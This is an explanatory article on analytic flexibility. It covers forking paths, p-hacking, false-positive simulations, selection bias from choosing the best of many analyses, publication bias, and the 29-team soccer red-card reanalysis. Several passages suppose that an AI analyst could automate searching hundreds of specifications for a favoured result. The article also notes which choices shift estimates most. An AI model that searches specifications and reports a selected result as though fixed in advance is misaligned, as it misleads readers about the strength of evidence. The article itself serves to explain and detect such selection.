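# Analytic Flexibility: Why One Data Set Can Support Different Conclusions, and How an AI Could Choose Among Them

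## The choices between a data set and a conclusion

Analytic flexibility is the range of analyses that a data set and a research question allow. An analyst has to decide which records to keep, how to score the outcome, what to hold constant and which statistical model to fit. Most of these decisions have more than one reasonable option, so two careful analysts can reach different conclusions from the same data. The problem is older than AI, but it matters more now that language models write and run analyses themselves, because they can try hundreds of versions before anyone reads the first.

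A *fork* is a choice with two or more defensible options. An *analysis path* is the complete set of choices that turns raw data into one reported result. A small example shows how quickly the paths multiply.

### One invented study, 144 paths

Suppose a city offers free mathematics tutoring in its secondary schools and wants to know whether the tutoring helps pupils pass the year-end exam. In this made-up example, the city has data on 1,000 pupils. Of the 400 who signed up for tutoring, 300 passed (75%). Of the 600 who did not, 400 passed (66.7%).

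The *effect estimate*, the analysis's best single figure for the size of the effect, is the gap between those rates, 8.3 percentage points. Researchers often express such a gap as an *odds ratio* instead. The odds of passing are 3 to 1 among tutored pupils (300 passes, 100 fails) and 2 to 1 among the others (400 passes, 200 fails), so the odds ratio is 3 divided by 2, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Tutored pupils pass only 1.125 times as often as the others (75% against 66.7%), so the odds ratio should not be read as a ratio of pass rates.

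Another thousand pupils would have produced a somewhat different gap. The *standard error*, here about 2.9 points, measures how much the estimate would typically vary across such samples. The 95% *confidence interval* extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, from 2.7 to 14.0 points (1.13 to 1.99 for the odds ratio). Over many valid applications of this procedure, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. This does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

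The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this far from "no effect" if tutoring did nothing and every other assumption behind the calculation held. Here it is 0.004. A result is *statistically significant* if its p-value is at or below a cut-off, by custom 0.05, so this result qualifies. This does not mean there is a 0.4% chance that tutoring is useless. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that this and related misreadings are widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) points out that one of the other assumptions behind a p-value, especially important here, is that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analysis to present.

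So far the analysis has compared pupils who signed up with pupils who did not, which is not quite what the city asked. The *estimand* is the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate, stated apart from the method. The city's estimand is the pass rate if all 1,000 pupils had taken the tutoring, minus the pass rate if none had. If stronger pupils were keener to sign up, the raw gap is a poor guide to it. The usual repair is to adjust for a *covariate*, a further variable that the analysis holds constant. Last year's grade is the obvious candidate:

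| Last year's grade | Tutored pupils who passed | Other pupils who passed |
|---|---|---|
| High | 250 of 300 (83%) | 250 of 300 (83%) |
| Low | 50 of 100 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| All | 300 of 400 (75%) | 400 of 600 (67%) |

Among pupils with similar grades the gap is zero. The whole 8.3 points came from who signed up.

Adjustment is only one of the forks. A modest list for this study looks like this:

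| Fork | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to exclude | nobody; pupils who changed schools during the year; those pupils and any with a private tutor | 3 |
| How to measure the outcome | a pass at the first sitting; a pass at the first sitting or the resit | 2 |
| What to adjust for | nothing; last year's grade; grade and family income; grade, income and this year's attendance | 4 |
| Which model | linear regression, which gives percentage points; logistic regression, which gives an odds ratio | 2 |
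| How to compute the standard error | the textbook formula; a "robust" one that lets the scatter differ between pupils; a "clustered" one that allows for pupils of one school resembling each other | 3 |

The options can be combined freely, so there are 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 144 paths, and they do not all lead to the same conclusion. Suppose the city gave poorer families priority, and poorer pupils pass less often at any given grade. Controlling for family income as well as last year's grade then raises the estimate from zero to 6.0 points, with a standard error of 2.8 and a p-value of 0.03. Switching to clustered standard errors does not change the estimate, but it raises the standard error to 3.6 and the p-value to 0.10, so the result is no longer significant.

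Five forks is a low count. Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*, list 34 *researcher degrees of freedom*, the choices an analyst is free to make while collecting, preparing and analysing data. Two concern the hypothesis, seven the design, four data collection, fifteen the analysis and six the reporting. The fifteen include all five tutoring forks, as well as the handling of missing data and the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test. With three options for handling missing data and two for the test, the 144 paths become 864. The checklist also draws attention to how experimenters take great care to keep the people who collect data from knowing which participants got the treatment, yet hand the analysis to someone who knows the hypothesis and gains if it holds up.

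### Leamer's complaint

Economists worried about this long before psychologists wrote checklists. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) described colleagues who fitted many models, perhaps thousands, and published the one or few they liked. Leamer thought this search was often well meant but made the standard theory of inference meaningless.

A larger sample reduces only part of the uncertainty in an estimate. Leamer described the total as *S* + *M*, where *S* is sampling uncertainty and *M* is the uncertainty that comes from a possibly wrong model. The standard error measures *S*, which shrinks as data accumulate. *M* stays the same at any sample size, and the data contain no information about how large it is. Leamer's illustration is a room of volunteers measuring the width of a coin with rulers. Three more rooms of volunteers would halve the standard error, but by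 then the rulers would be the main limit on accuracy, and switching to a micrometer would help more than adding volunteers.

Leamer's example was capital punishment. A regression on murder rates in 44 American states in 1950 implied that each execution prevented about 13 murders (an estimate of −13.22, standard error 7.2). Leamer then imagined five researchers, each convinced that certain variables belonged in the model and free to manipulate the rest. One who insisted only on the punishment variables could get any estimate from 22.56 to 0.86 fewer murders per execution. One who saw murder as a product of poverty could get anything from 25.59 fewer to 12.37 more. For three of the five, the range included estimates that executions *caused* murders, and Leamer concluded that the finding was too fragile to believe. These ranges are outer limits, because Leamer allowed any weighted combination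 of the doubtful variables, and a sensible analyst would probably not reach them.

Leamer wanted researchers to publish how their conclusions vary with their assumptions, instead of a single result. In *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, Angrist and Pischke later judged that this kind of sensitivity analysis had done some good, but that better research design had made a far bigger difference. The tutoring study partly supports their view. If the city had assigned places by lottery, last year's grades would have balanced on average between the groups, and the choice of covariates would matter much less. The analyst would still have to decide how to handle exclusions, resits and standard errors.

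### Errors, different questions and different answers

Two analyses of the tutoring data may disagree because one of them contains an error. For example, the file might use the code 99 for pupils who missed the exam, and one analyst might read it as a mark of 99 and count those pupils as passes. Nobody would defend that reading once it was noticed, and correcting it would end the disagreement.

Or the analysts may have answered different questions. The 8.3 points are a good answer to "do pupils in the programme pass more often?" but a bad one to "what does tutoring do?" Adjusting for this year's attendance changes the question again, because if tutoring works partly by getting pupils to come to school, the adjusted figure leaves out that part of the effect. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, endorse a warning by the psychologist Uri Simonsohn and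 co-authors that results with and without a set of covariates usually answer different questions. This mismatch is easy to miss when a hypothesis is stated in words. "Tutoring helps" fits a dozen statistical tests, which is an example of what Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, call a "one-to-many mapping from scientific to statistical hypotheses".

The hard case is when analysts reach different but defensible answers to the same question. Suppose two analysts agree on the estimand and have corrected any errors, but their file records family income only as a neighbourhood average. One adjusts for it, reasoning that a crude measure is better than none, and gets 6.0 points. The other leaves it out, arguing that it is mostly noise and that last year's grade already reflects a pupil's circumstances, and gets zero. Disagreement on this scale also occurs with real data. The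 Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* reports that of 29 teams given the same file on soccer red cards and players' skin tone, 20 found a significant link and nine did not.

### Who decides what is defensible

A *defensible analysis* here is one in which competent reviewers find no major methodological error. Reviewers differ on what counts as a major error. One who holds the city strictly to its estimand would reject analyses that adjust for nothing and those that adjust for attendance, which leaves 72 of the 144 paths. If the same reviewer also insists on clustered standard errors because pupils share schools, 24 remain. A more lenient reviewer might accept all 144.

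Steegen and colleagues (2016), who proposed running every reasonable version of an analysis, observed that researchers often choose among options arbitrarily and usually give no justification. Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that many of these choices only look arbitrary. They distinguish cases where the options are equivalent in principle, cases where one option is better on stated grounds, and cases where nobody knows enough to tell. They cite a study of teenagers' well-being that included more than 15,000 shortened versions of questionnaires. One full questionnaire had 25 items and a reliability (the share of variation in scores that is signal and not noise) of about 0.80. A single item from it would have a reliability of about 0.14. If the two are treated as interchangeable, results from poor measures can far outnumber those from the good one. The problem grows with the number of choices.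 If an analysis involves five choices between two options, and one option is better each time, only one of the 32 possible combinations (3%) uses the better option throughout.

The political scientists Michael Ganslmeier and Tim Vlandas had this argument in public with the sociologist Katrin Auspurg in 2025. According to *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on charting such results, Auspurg objected that many of the 3.6 billion specifications (paths written out as models that a computer can run) in one of their studies lacked a good justification. She argued that a few thoughtful models test robustness better than billions of regressions, and that the unjustified ones make social science look far more uncertain than it is, according to LMU Munich's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025). In *Reply to Auspurg*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) answered that scholars disagree about what is justified: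 which controls to leave out, which countries to include, and which of several indices of democracy to trust. They argued that narrowing the set beforehand may assume away the disagreement under study. They added that even among the models Auspurg kept, more than 65% of the coefficients linking union membership to social spending were not significant. This last point is weaker than it sounds, because a non-significant result is compatible with many effect sizes, including the one a significant result reports. Their main point is harder to dismiss, though it does not justify using a model whose statistical assumptions don't hold.

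Some researchers have tried to guide this judgement. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) proposes a ranking of justifications that places a choice derived from a tested causal model above one based on features of the data at hand. It also warns against relying on software defaults and custom. The ranking helps only when the analyst can tell where a choice belongs in it. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) argues that every specification should come with a justification that others can criticise, but reports difficulty deciding whether the choice of machine-learning algorithm in one of its own case studies was arbitrary.

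### How a result can pick its own path

When there are several defensible ways to analyze the data, the results can influence which one a reader sees. *P-hacking* is trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result and reporting that one. *Forking paths* means that an analyst may run only one analysis, but would have run a different one if the data had been different. *Selective reporting* is choosing which completed analyses to report based on what they show, whether or not the aim was significance.

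Only p-hacking requires searching for a significant result, and Gelman and Loken doubt that researchers regularly do this. They think analysts more often look at the data, make a reasonable choice, and never notice that different data would have made another choice seem just as reasonable. Wicherts and colleagues similarly describe most of their 34 items as arbitrary choices that somebody has to make, which a researcher can exploit but need not. An analyst can therefore truthfully say "I ran one test" and still report a p-value that is weaker evidence than it appears to be.

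## How choosing an analysis after seeing the data distorts the result

When there is no effect, a test at the 5% level should give a significant result, called a *false positive*, 5% of the time. That rate holds for an analysis fixed in advance. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how far it rises when a researcher tries a few common variations of the analysis and reports whichever gave a significant result.

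### Four ordinary freedoms

"False-Positive Psychology" starts by showing the problem in an experiment with real people. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental that came free with Windows 7, and then gave their birth dates. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger (20.1 against 21.5 years, p = 0.04). A song can't change someone's age, yet every statement in the write-up was true. The write-up left out that there had been 34 students and a third song, and that the questionnaire had a dozen items, including one on Canadian quarterbacks. It also left out that the researchers had checked the results after roughly every ten participants, with no rule for when to stop, and that the p-value was 0.33 without the adjustment for fathers' ages.

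For each scenario, Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 random samples, starting with two groups of 20 that had no true difference between them. They then counted how often at least one of the available analyses gave a significant result.

| Freedom | What the simulated researcher could do | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | test either of two outcomes (correlation 0.5) or their average | 9.5% |
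| Sample size | test at 20 people per group, then add 10 per group if the result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Covariate | ignore gender, adjust for it, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Conditions | run three conditions, then compare any two or test for a trend across all three | 12.6% |
| Outcome and sample size | | 14.4% |
| Outcome, sample size and covariate | | 30.9% |
| All four | | 60.7% |

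A stricter cut-off still leaves many false positives. With all four freedoms, 21.5% of samples gave a result below 0.01. Testing more often also raises the false positive rate. A researcher who starts with 10 people per group and tests again after each further pair, up to 50 per group, gets a false positive 22% of the time.

The 60.7% applies to a researcher who uses all four freedoms and accepts any significant result. The share of published findings that are false also depends on how often researchers do this and how many of their hypotheses are true, so the 60.7% is not an estimate of that share. But researchers in real studies have more than four freedoms, and most of these have more than two or three options.

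Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, later simulated twelve strategies. Choosing among ten uncorrelated outcomes gave about 40% false positives, and trying a dozen ways of removing outliers gave almost 30%. Larger samples helped little, since picking the best outcome produced false positives about as often with 300 people per group as with 30. The simulations assume someone who works by hand and knows a handful of outlier rules, so they leave out testing every combination of covariates, which would require automation. An AI analyst, a language model that writes and runs its own analysis code, could automate those tests.

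### From one test to twenty

If there is no effect, a single test at level *a* avoids a false positive with probability 1 − *a*. For *k* independent tests, the chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − *a*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*.

At the 5% level this comes to 40% for ten tests, which matches the simulation with ten uncorrelated outcomes, and 64% for twenty.

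Analyses of the same data are rarely independent, though. The simulated researcher with two outcomes ran three tests, which would have produced at least one false positive 14.3% of the time if they had been independent. The actual rate was 9.5%, because the outcomes were correlated and the third test used their average. If two outcomes were perfectly correlated, testing the second would not raise the rate at all. For the same reason, the 144 paths through the tutoring data in the previous section are far less likely to produce a false positive than 144 independent tests, which would produce at least one 99.9% of the time.

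### Why running only one test is no defence

Gelman and Loken argue that a researcher who runs only one test can raise the error rate as much as one who runs several, if the choice of test depended on the data. They call this problem forking paths. A p-value describes how often a result at least this extreme would turn up across all the data sets that chance might have produced, so it depends on which test the researcher would have run on each of them.

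In a variation on the tutoring study, suppose tutoring does nothing and the analyst plots the results separately for equal numbers of boys and girls. The gap looks bigger among girls, which seems plausible, so the analyst tests only the girls. Because the analyst tests the group with the larger gap, the result is significant whenever either group's would be. The false-positive rate is therefore 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, rather than 5%, the same as if the analyst had tested both groups and reported the better result.

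Gelman and Loken's own examples come from published psychology. In 2013 Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink than women at other points in the menstrual cycle. The theory was that red signals sexual interest. Several parts of the analysis could have followed the data:

- **Colour.** The study combined red and pink. A pattern in only one of them would also have fitted the theory.
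- **Days.** It counted days 6 to 14 as fertile and compared them with all other days. A similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and dropped the rest. If many women had worn red in the first few days of the cycle, following that precedent would have looked like good practice.
- **Sample.** The pattern appeared among both college students and adults recruited online. Had it appeared in only one group, the difference in age could have explained why.

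Three colour groupings, two sets of comparison days and three samples (students, adults or both) already allow 18 tests compatible with the theory. Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis from earlier work. Gelman and Loken accept that the hypothesis was fixed in advance, but it still left open which of these tests to run.

The obvious objection is that this faults researchers for what they would have done with different data. A researcher can insist that the analysis would have been the same. Gelman and Loken find that hard to believe when nobody registered the plan beforehand and a sister study made other choices. That is a fair reason for doubt, but it doesn't settle any particular case or give a corrected p-value. Nobody can say whether the true error rate of the shirt study was 6% or 60%, because nobody can go back and give Beall and Tracy different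 data. Researchers can rerun an AI analyst on different data, which is the idea behind the replay correction described in "Detecting and correcting a selected analysis".

Gelman and Loken say that when researchers choose an analysis after seeing the data, the paper is exploratory and its p-value should not count as strong evidence. They have some sympathy for the possible objection that a paper ought to report what the data showed, so its analysis naturally follows the data. They also say that the problem matters much less where effects are large and measurements are precise.

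*The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), the magazine version of Gelman and Loken's essay, describes a study in which Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl found that political extremists saw shades of grey as closer to black or white. Before publishing, the researchers repeated the study on a large new sample with the analysis fixed in advance. Based on the first estimate, they had a 99% chance of a significant result, but they got p = 0.59. The 99% was probably too high because it relied on the first estimate, and estimates that get attention for being significant tend to be too large.

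### How far the best of many estimates lies above zero

The size of this exaggeration is easiest to see when the true effect is zero. Suppose an analyst runs *K* equally precise analyses and reports the largest estimate. Measured in standard errors, each estimate is then a draw from the *standard normal* distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the draws are independent, the reported estimate is on average as high as the expected maximum of *K* such draws, here called *E*(*K*). Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, gives a close approximation:

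*E*(*K*) ≈ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*K*) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ke*))

Here γ is about 0.577, *e* is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a standard normal draw falls below with probability *p*. For *K* = 100 the formula gives 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.5.

Pav writes about finance, where traders test many strategies on past prices and keep the one with the best *Sharpe ratio*, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. With four years of daily data, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.5, so the best of 100 worthless, unrelated strategies would show a ratio of about 1.25 on average. Pav does not expect even good strategies to have a true ratio much above 2.5.

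Different analyses of one data set resemble each other more than unrelated trading strategies do. If every pair of estimates has the same correlation *r*, each estimate can be written as a shared part plus a part of its own:

estimate *i* = √*r* × *S* + √(1 − *r*) × *O*ᵢ

*S* and all the *O*ᵢ are independent standard normal draws. *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) uses the same decomposition. In the tutoring study, *S* is the luck of which thousand pupils the city happened to have that year. It moves all the estimates up or down together, so choosing among them cannot exploit it. The analyst can pick only the largest *O*ᵢ. Since *S* averages zero, the reported estimate lies on average

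√(1 − *r*) × *E*(*K*)

standard errors above zero. Tan, Simon and Witten (2014), in *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence*, prove this for estimates that share the same true effect. They were studying gene-expression data, in which researchers follow up the largest of thousands of correlated estimates, and they note that the bias all but disappears as the correlation approaches 1.

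| Number of analyses | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

*Average height of the best estimate above a true effect of zero, in standard errors.*

With a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, as in the tutoring study, the best of 100 analyses of tutoring that had no effect would show an average gain of 7.3 points if the analyses were independent, and 3.3 points if they had a correlation of 0.8. The chance of finding at least one significant result in the desired direction would be 92% with independent analyses and about 18% with the correlated ones. A single fixed analysis would have a 2.5% chance, so choosing among even highly correlated analyses produces a false positive about seven times as often as it should.

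The table also shows that the number of analyses matters less than how different they are. Going from 100 to 1,000 analyses at *r* = 0.8 adds only 0.3 standard errors, while lowering the correlation from 0.8 to 0.5 adds 0.7. In practice, clustering the standard errors does not change the estimate, but switching to another outcome can change it a lot. An analyst who wants a particular answer will therefore gain most from choices that bring in different variables or different people.

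A bigger sample shrinks the exaggeration measured in percentage points, because it shrinks the standard error. It does not shrink the exaggeration measured in standard errors, which explains why a bigger sample did so little to prevent false positives in Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulations. Because the 100 analyses are correlated, they share some sampling error. If chance pushes that shared error up, all 100 estimates will be too high, and their agreement will look more reassuring than it should. A flaw common to all the models, such as a missing covariate, can also make their agreement misleading, and the formula does not account for such flaws.

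### What a selected report tells its reader

Suppose a report gives a correct estimate, standard error and p-value, and anyone who reruns the code gets the same figures. How much the report should change a reader's mind depends on how likely the analyst was to produce such a report if the effect is real, and how likely if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the prior odds that the effect is real by the ratio of the first probability to the second.

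Suppose a reader thinks an effect has a 50% chance of being real. A fixed test has 80% *power* (an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real) and a 5% false positive rate. The ratio of these chances is 80 to 5, or 16, so a significant result raises the probability that the effect is real from 50% to 94%. Now suppose the analyst instead searches until something supports the claim, and succeeds 99% of the time when the effect is real and 80% of the time when it is not. About 31 independent tests at the 5% level would produce that 80%. The ratio is now 99 to 80, or 1.24, so finding support should raise the reader's probability only from 50% to 55%. If the analyst found no support and reported that, the result would be far more informative, lowering the probability from 50% to about 5%.

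Both reports look the same. A reader who mistakes the searching analyst for the one with a fixed test will be 94% sure after one report and 99.6% sure after a second based on new data, when they should be only 60% sure after both. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* models how claims become accepted as fact through a series of published results, and finds that p-hacking makes false claims much more likely to be accepted.

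*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that p-hacking also makes real effects easier to detect. In its illustration, p-hacking raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 10% and power from 20% to 40%. The ratio of power to false positives stays at 4, so a significant result is as strong evidence of a real effect as it was before. A little flexibility in a low-powered study may therefore barely weaken the evidence. The argument cannot hold for a long search, because power cannot exceed 100% while the false-positive rate keeps rising towards 100%. With the 60.7% false-positive rate from the simulation of all four freedoms, a significant result would raise the probability that an effect is real from 50% to only 62%, even with perfect power. The argument also concerns only whether an effect exists, and p-hacking still inflates the estimate of its size.

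### Signs of selection in published research

Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used a language model to code 101,475 articles from 156 political science journals. They first checked the model's coding against that of trained graduate students. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94% reported at least one significant result in the abstract. Only 1.7% reported nothing but *null results*, meaning results that were not significant.

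For comparison, Briggs and colleagues estimate how common null results should be. They assume that average power in the field is 25% and, generously, that three quarters of the hypotheses political scientists test are true. The expected share of null results among individual tests is then 1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05), or 80%.

The gap between 80% and the 94% of abstracts with a significant result exaggerates the problem somewhat, since a study with several tests can honestly find a significant result in one of them. The share of abstracts that report only null results is a better guide. If each study ran five independent tests, each with an 80% chance of a null result, a third of studies (0.8⁵) would find nothing significant. With ten tests, 11% would. In the journals, only 1.7% of abstracts report only null results. With five tests per study, and assuming that studies with a significant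 result are always published, a study with no significant result has about a 4% chance of being published with any null result in its abstract.

We cannot tell from these figures who selects the results. Researchers may drop disappointing projects, search for a better specification or leave null results out of the abstract, and editors may reject the null results that are submitted. Briggs and colleagues cite a study of confidential journal submissions by Abel Brodeur and co-authors, which found that results were already bunched suspiciously when first submitted and that peer review changed the pattern little. This suggests that the authors do the selecting, though they may be anticipating what editors want.

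*Preregistered* articles, for which researchers recorded their plan before seeing the data, did somewhat better, with 6.3% reporting only null results. But 93% still reported at least one significant result. The difference is larger in psychology for registered reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. Briggs and colleagues cite a comparison in which 96% of standard articles had significant results, against 44% of registered reports. Some of that difference may come from researchers choosing the format for riskier hypotheses.

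P-hacking can either increase or reduce the exaggeration caused by publication bias. Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, distinguish "fast" p-hacking, which produces a nearly independent result each time (for example, by rerunning a whole experiment), from "slow" p-hacking, which shifts the result a little at a time, perhaps by moving the cut-off for outliers. In their model, fast p-hacking always makes published estimates more exaggerated. Slow p-hacking increases the exaggeration when journals only mildly prefer significant results, but reduces it when the preference is strong. Under a strong preference, the estimates published without p-hacking are mainly those that are large by luck, and slow p-hacking lowers the published average by adding results just above the significance threshold.

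Cai and colleagues fitted the model to two bodies of research and estimated that p-hacking had removed as much as 54% of the bias in studies of behavioural nudges but had increased the bias in studies of development aid and growth by 27%. They call this evidence suggestive, and it depends on the assumption that the true effects follow a normal distribution. The findings also do not justify p-hacking, which still produces more false positives.

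Researchers can sometimes detect selection from the published numbers alone. Faridani (2025), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, examined 19,155 *t-statistics* (estimates divided by their standard errors) from 641 articles in top economics journals. The paper tested whether honest reporting of any set of true effects could have produced the observed distribution. The test rejected that possibility for all four research designs studied, including randomised trials. It did not reject it for 17,680 t-statistics from 5,310 large medical trials.

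A clean result on such a test does not prove that the reporting was honest. Faridani gives the example of a field in which true effects follow a standard normal distribution and every researcher reports the larger of two t-statistics. Each published t-statistic is then the true effect plus the larger of two standard normal noise draws. Honest reporting would produce the same distribution in a field where the true effects were distributed like the larger of two such draws and the noise was a single draw. The average true effect in that second field would be 0.56 standard errors instead of zero, but no analysis of the published t-statistics could tell the two fields apart.

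Faridani extends this to the best of *k* analyses with correlation *r*. The selection is undetectable if the true effects include a normally distributed component whose variance, in squared standard errors, is at least (1 − *r*)(1 − 1/*k*). For 100 independent analyses, that component needs a standard deviation of about 1 standard error. If the analyses have a correlation of 0.8, about 0.45 standard errors is enough. Similarity between analyses therefore makes the selection easier to hide, though it also limits how much a chooser can gain.

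## The soccer red-card study and its reanalysis

In a many-analyst study, independent teams answer the same question with the same data. In the best-known one, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give red cards, which send a player off for the rest of the match, more often to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Unlike the analysts in the last section, these teams had little reason to let the results steer their analysis, because every team knew that the others would see its work and that nobody needed a significant result to get published. Their results still differed. Researchers have since given the same file to AI analysts, as "Steering an AI analyst with beliefs and requests" describes.

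### The file and the teams

A sports statistics company supplied records on all 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in the 2012–13 season. The records cover each player's career up to June 2014 and include 3,147 referees. Each of the file's 146,028 rows pairs one player with one referee and gives the number of matches they shared and the yellow and red cards the player received in them. The file has no information on individual matches or minutes played.

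Two raters who did not know the research question judged the skin tone of 1,586 players from photographs, on a five-point scale from very light to very dark. Their ratings agreed closely (a correlation of 0.92), although one rater put 626 players in the lightest category and the other put 451. The organisers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so the odds ratios in the study compare a player with very dark skin to one with very light skin.

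The file also gave each player's position, height, weight, age, club and league country. The last three were as of 2014, when the company's data were collected, even for a red card from years earlier. Rows that share a player or a referee are not independent, because a rough player or a strict referee raises the count in many rows. Each team also had to decide what to do about that.

The organisers recruited analysts through Twitter, blogs and word of mouth. Thirty-three teams submitted a first analysis and 29 a final one. Of the 61 analysts on those 29 teams, 38 had a PhD and 24 had published on methods or statistics. Each team worked alone at first. The organisers then circulated the methods without the results, so each team received comments from about five others before it saw any other team's estimate. Teams could then revise their analyses. After submitting final reports, they read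 each other's results and argued about them by e-mail.

The liveliest argument was over whether to adjust for club and league. Ten teams had adjusted for one or both, and the organisers asked them to rerun their models without those variables. Their median odds ratio rose from 1.25 to 1.32. The organisers then let each team choose which version to keep, and four final models still adjusted for club. Daniel Molden, one of the analysts, called this adjustment a major mistake. Between 150 and 200 players per league move each year, so a player's club in a single year is a poor guide to where he earned a red card a decade before. If Molden is right, those analyses are not defensible in the sense used here.

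### What the teams reported

The 29 teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant positive link, and the other nine found no significant link. The teams used 21 different sets of covariates. They all took the number of games into account, and player position was the only other covariate that more than half of them included.

An odds ratio of 1.31 means a small absolute difference here, because red cards are rare. Players received about 4.3 per 1,000 games. If that is the rate for a player with very light skin, a player with very dark skin would get 5.6. The difference is one extra red card in about 750 games, or about a third of a card over the 240 games that the average player in the data had played. The lowest estimate of the odds ratio would give the player with very dark skin 3.8 red cards per 1,000 games, and the highest would give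 12.5.

Most teams were much closer together than those extremes suggest. The middle half of the estimates lies between 1.21 and 1.39. Some of the teams outside and inside that band show what moved the numbers:

| Team | Model | Treatment of repeated players and referees | Covariates | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | negative binomial (for counts) | none | 0 | 1.39 (1.17 to 1.65) |
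| 5 | logistic | separate baselines | 0 | 1.38 (1.10 to 1.75) |
| 14 | linear | clustered standard errors | 6 | 1.21 (0.97 to 1.46) |
| 17 | logistic, Bayesian | separate baselines | 2 | 0.96 (0.77 to 1.18) |
| 10 | linear | separate baselines | 3 | 1.03 (1.01 to 1.05) |
| 21 | Tobit | clustered standard errors | 3 | 2.88 (1.03 to 11.47) |
| 27 | Poisson (for counts of rare events) | none | 1 | 2.93 (0.11 to 78.66) |

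*Seven of the 29 final analyses. "Separate baselines" means that the model lets players, referees or both differ in their usual rate of red cards. The covariates do not include the number of games.*

Teams 8 and 5 are the cleanest comparison. Neither used covariates. Team 8 ignored the fact that players and referees appear in more than one row, while Team 5 gave each player and referee its own baseline. The teams also used different types of model, but their estimates are almost identical. Team 5's interval is about a third wider on the log scale, as expected, because treating related rows as independent makes an estimate look more precise than it is.

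A Poisson regression with position as its only covariate gives an estimate of 1.34, not far below the 1.39 that Team 8 got without position. Position ought to matter more, because centre backs and defensive midfielders get a red card in 0.56% of their games, against 0.25% for attacking and right midfielders, and the two defensive positions have more than twice the share of dark-skinned players (15.2% against 6.4%).

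The club covariate had more influence. *Many analysts, one dataset* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, accepted manuscript with online supplement) includes a one-sentence summary from each team. Team 14 wrote that skin tone was significant without club as a covariate and not significant with it. Team 17 reported that the evidence for an effect disappeared when it removed seven outliers, 0.3% of its data. When a team raised the problem of outliers in the e-mail discussion, other teams checked their own results and found that a few extreme cases did not drive them.

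### Two extreme estimates

The two highest estimates, 2.88 and 2.93, make the study's range look dramatic, and neither is good evidence of a large effect.

Team 21 did not report an odds ratio. It used a Tobit regression, which treats the number of red cards as a continuous tendency that shows only when it rises above zero, and it reported a slope of 0.28. To put all teams on one scale, Silberzahn and colleagues treated such slopes as correlations and converted them with a standard formula, in which *r* is the correlation:

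log odds ratio = (π / √3) × 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²)

With *r* = 0.28 this gives an odds ratio of 2.88, exactly the published figure. But a correlation of 0.28 would be enormous for an event this rare. In the file, skin tone has a standard deviation of about 0.30, and whether a player received a red card in a given game has a standard deviation of about 0.065. An odds ratio of 1.31 implies an effect of 0.13 percentage points, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.0013 × 0.30 / 0.065, or 0.006. Team 21 itself described skin colour as "weakly related" to red cards.

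The formula can also understate an effect. It converts a correlation of 0.006 to an odds ratio of 1.02, although the true odds ratio in this example is 1.31. Team 10 reported a slope of 0.01, which became 1.03, one of the lowest estimates in the study. That slope may well describe an effect as large as the median team's. Three of the six teams with linear models had their results converted from other units, so the conversion may partly explain why linear models had a lower median (1.21) than logistic models (1.34) or Poisson models (1.36).

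Team 27's estimate of 2.93 has an interval from 0.11 to 78.66, which rules out almost nothing. In its summary, the team reported a different figure, 8.24, and said it was not significant.

The split of 20 teams against nine also needs care, because it is based only on whether each team's interval excluded 1, not on what the team concluded. Team 4 is one of the 20, with an interval of 1.20 to 1.21, but it wrote that its results suggested "no meaningful effect". Team 1, one of the nine, wrote that it had found small amounts of referee bias.

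### Beliefs, expertise and peer ratings

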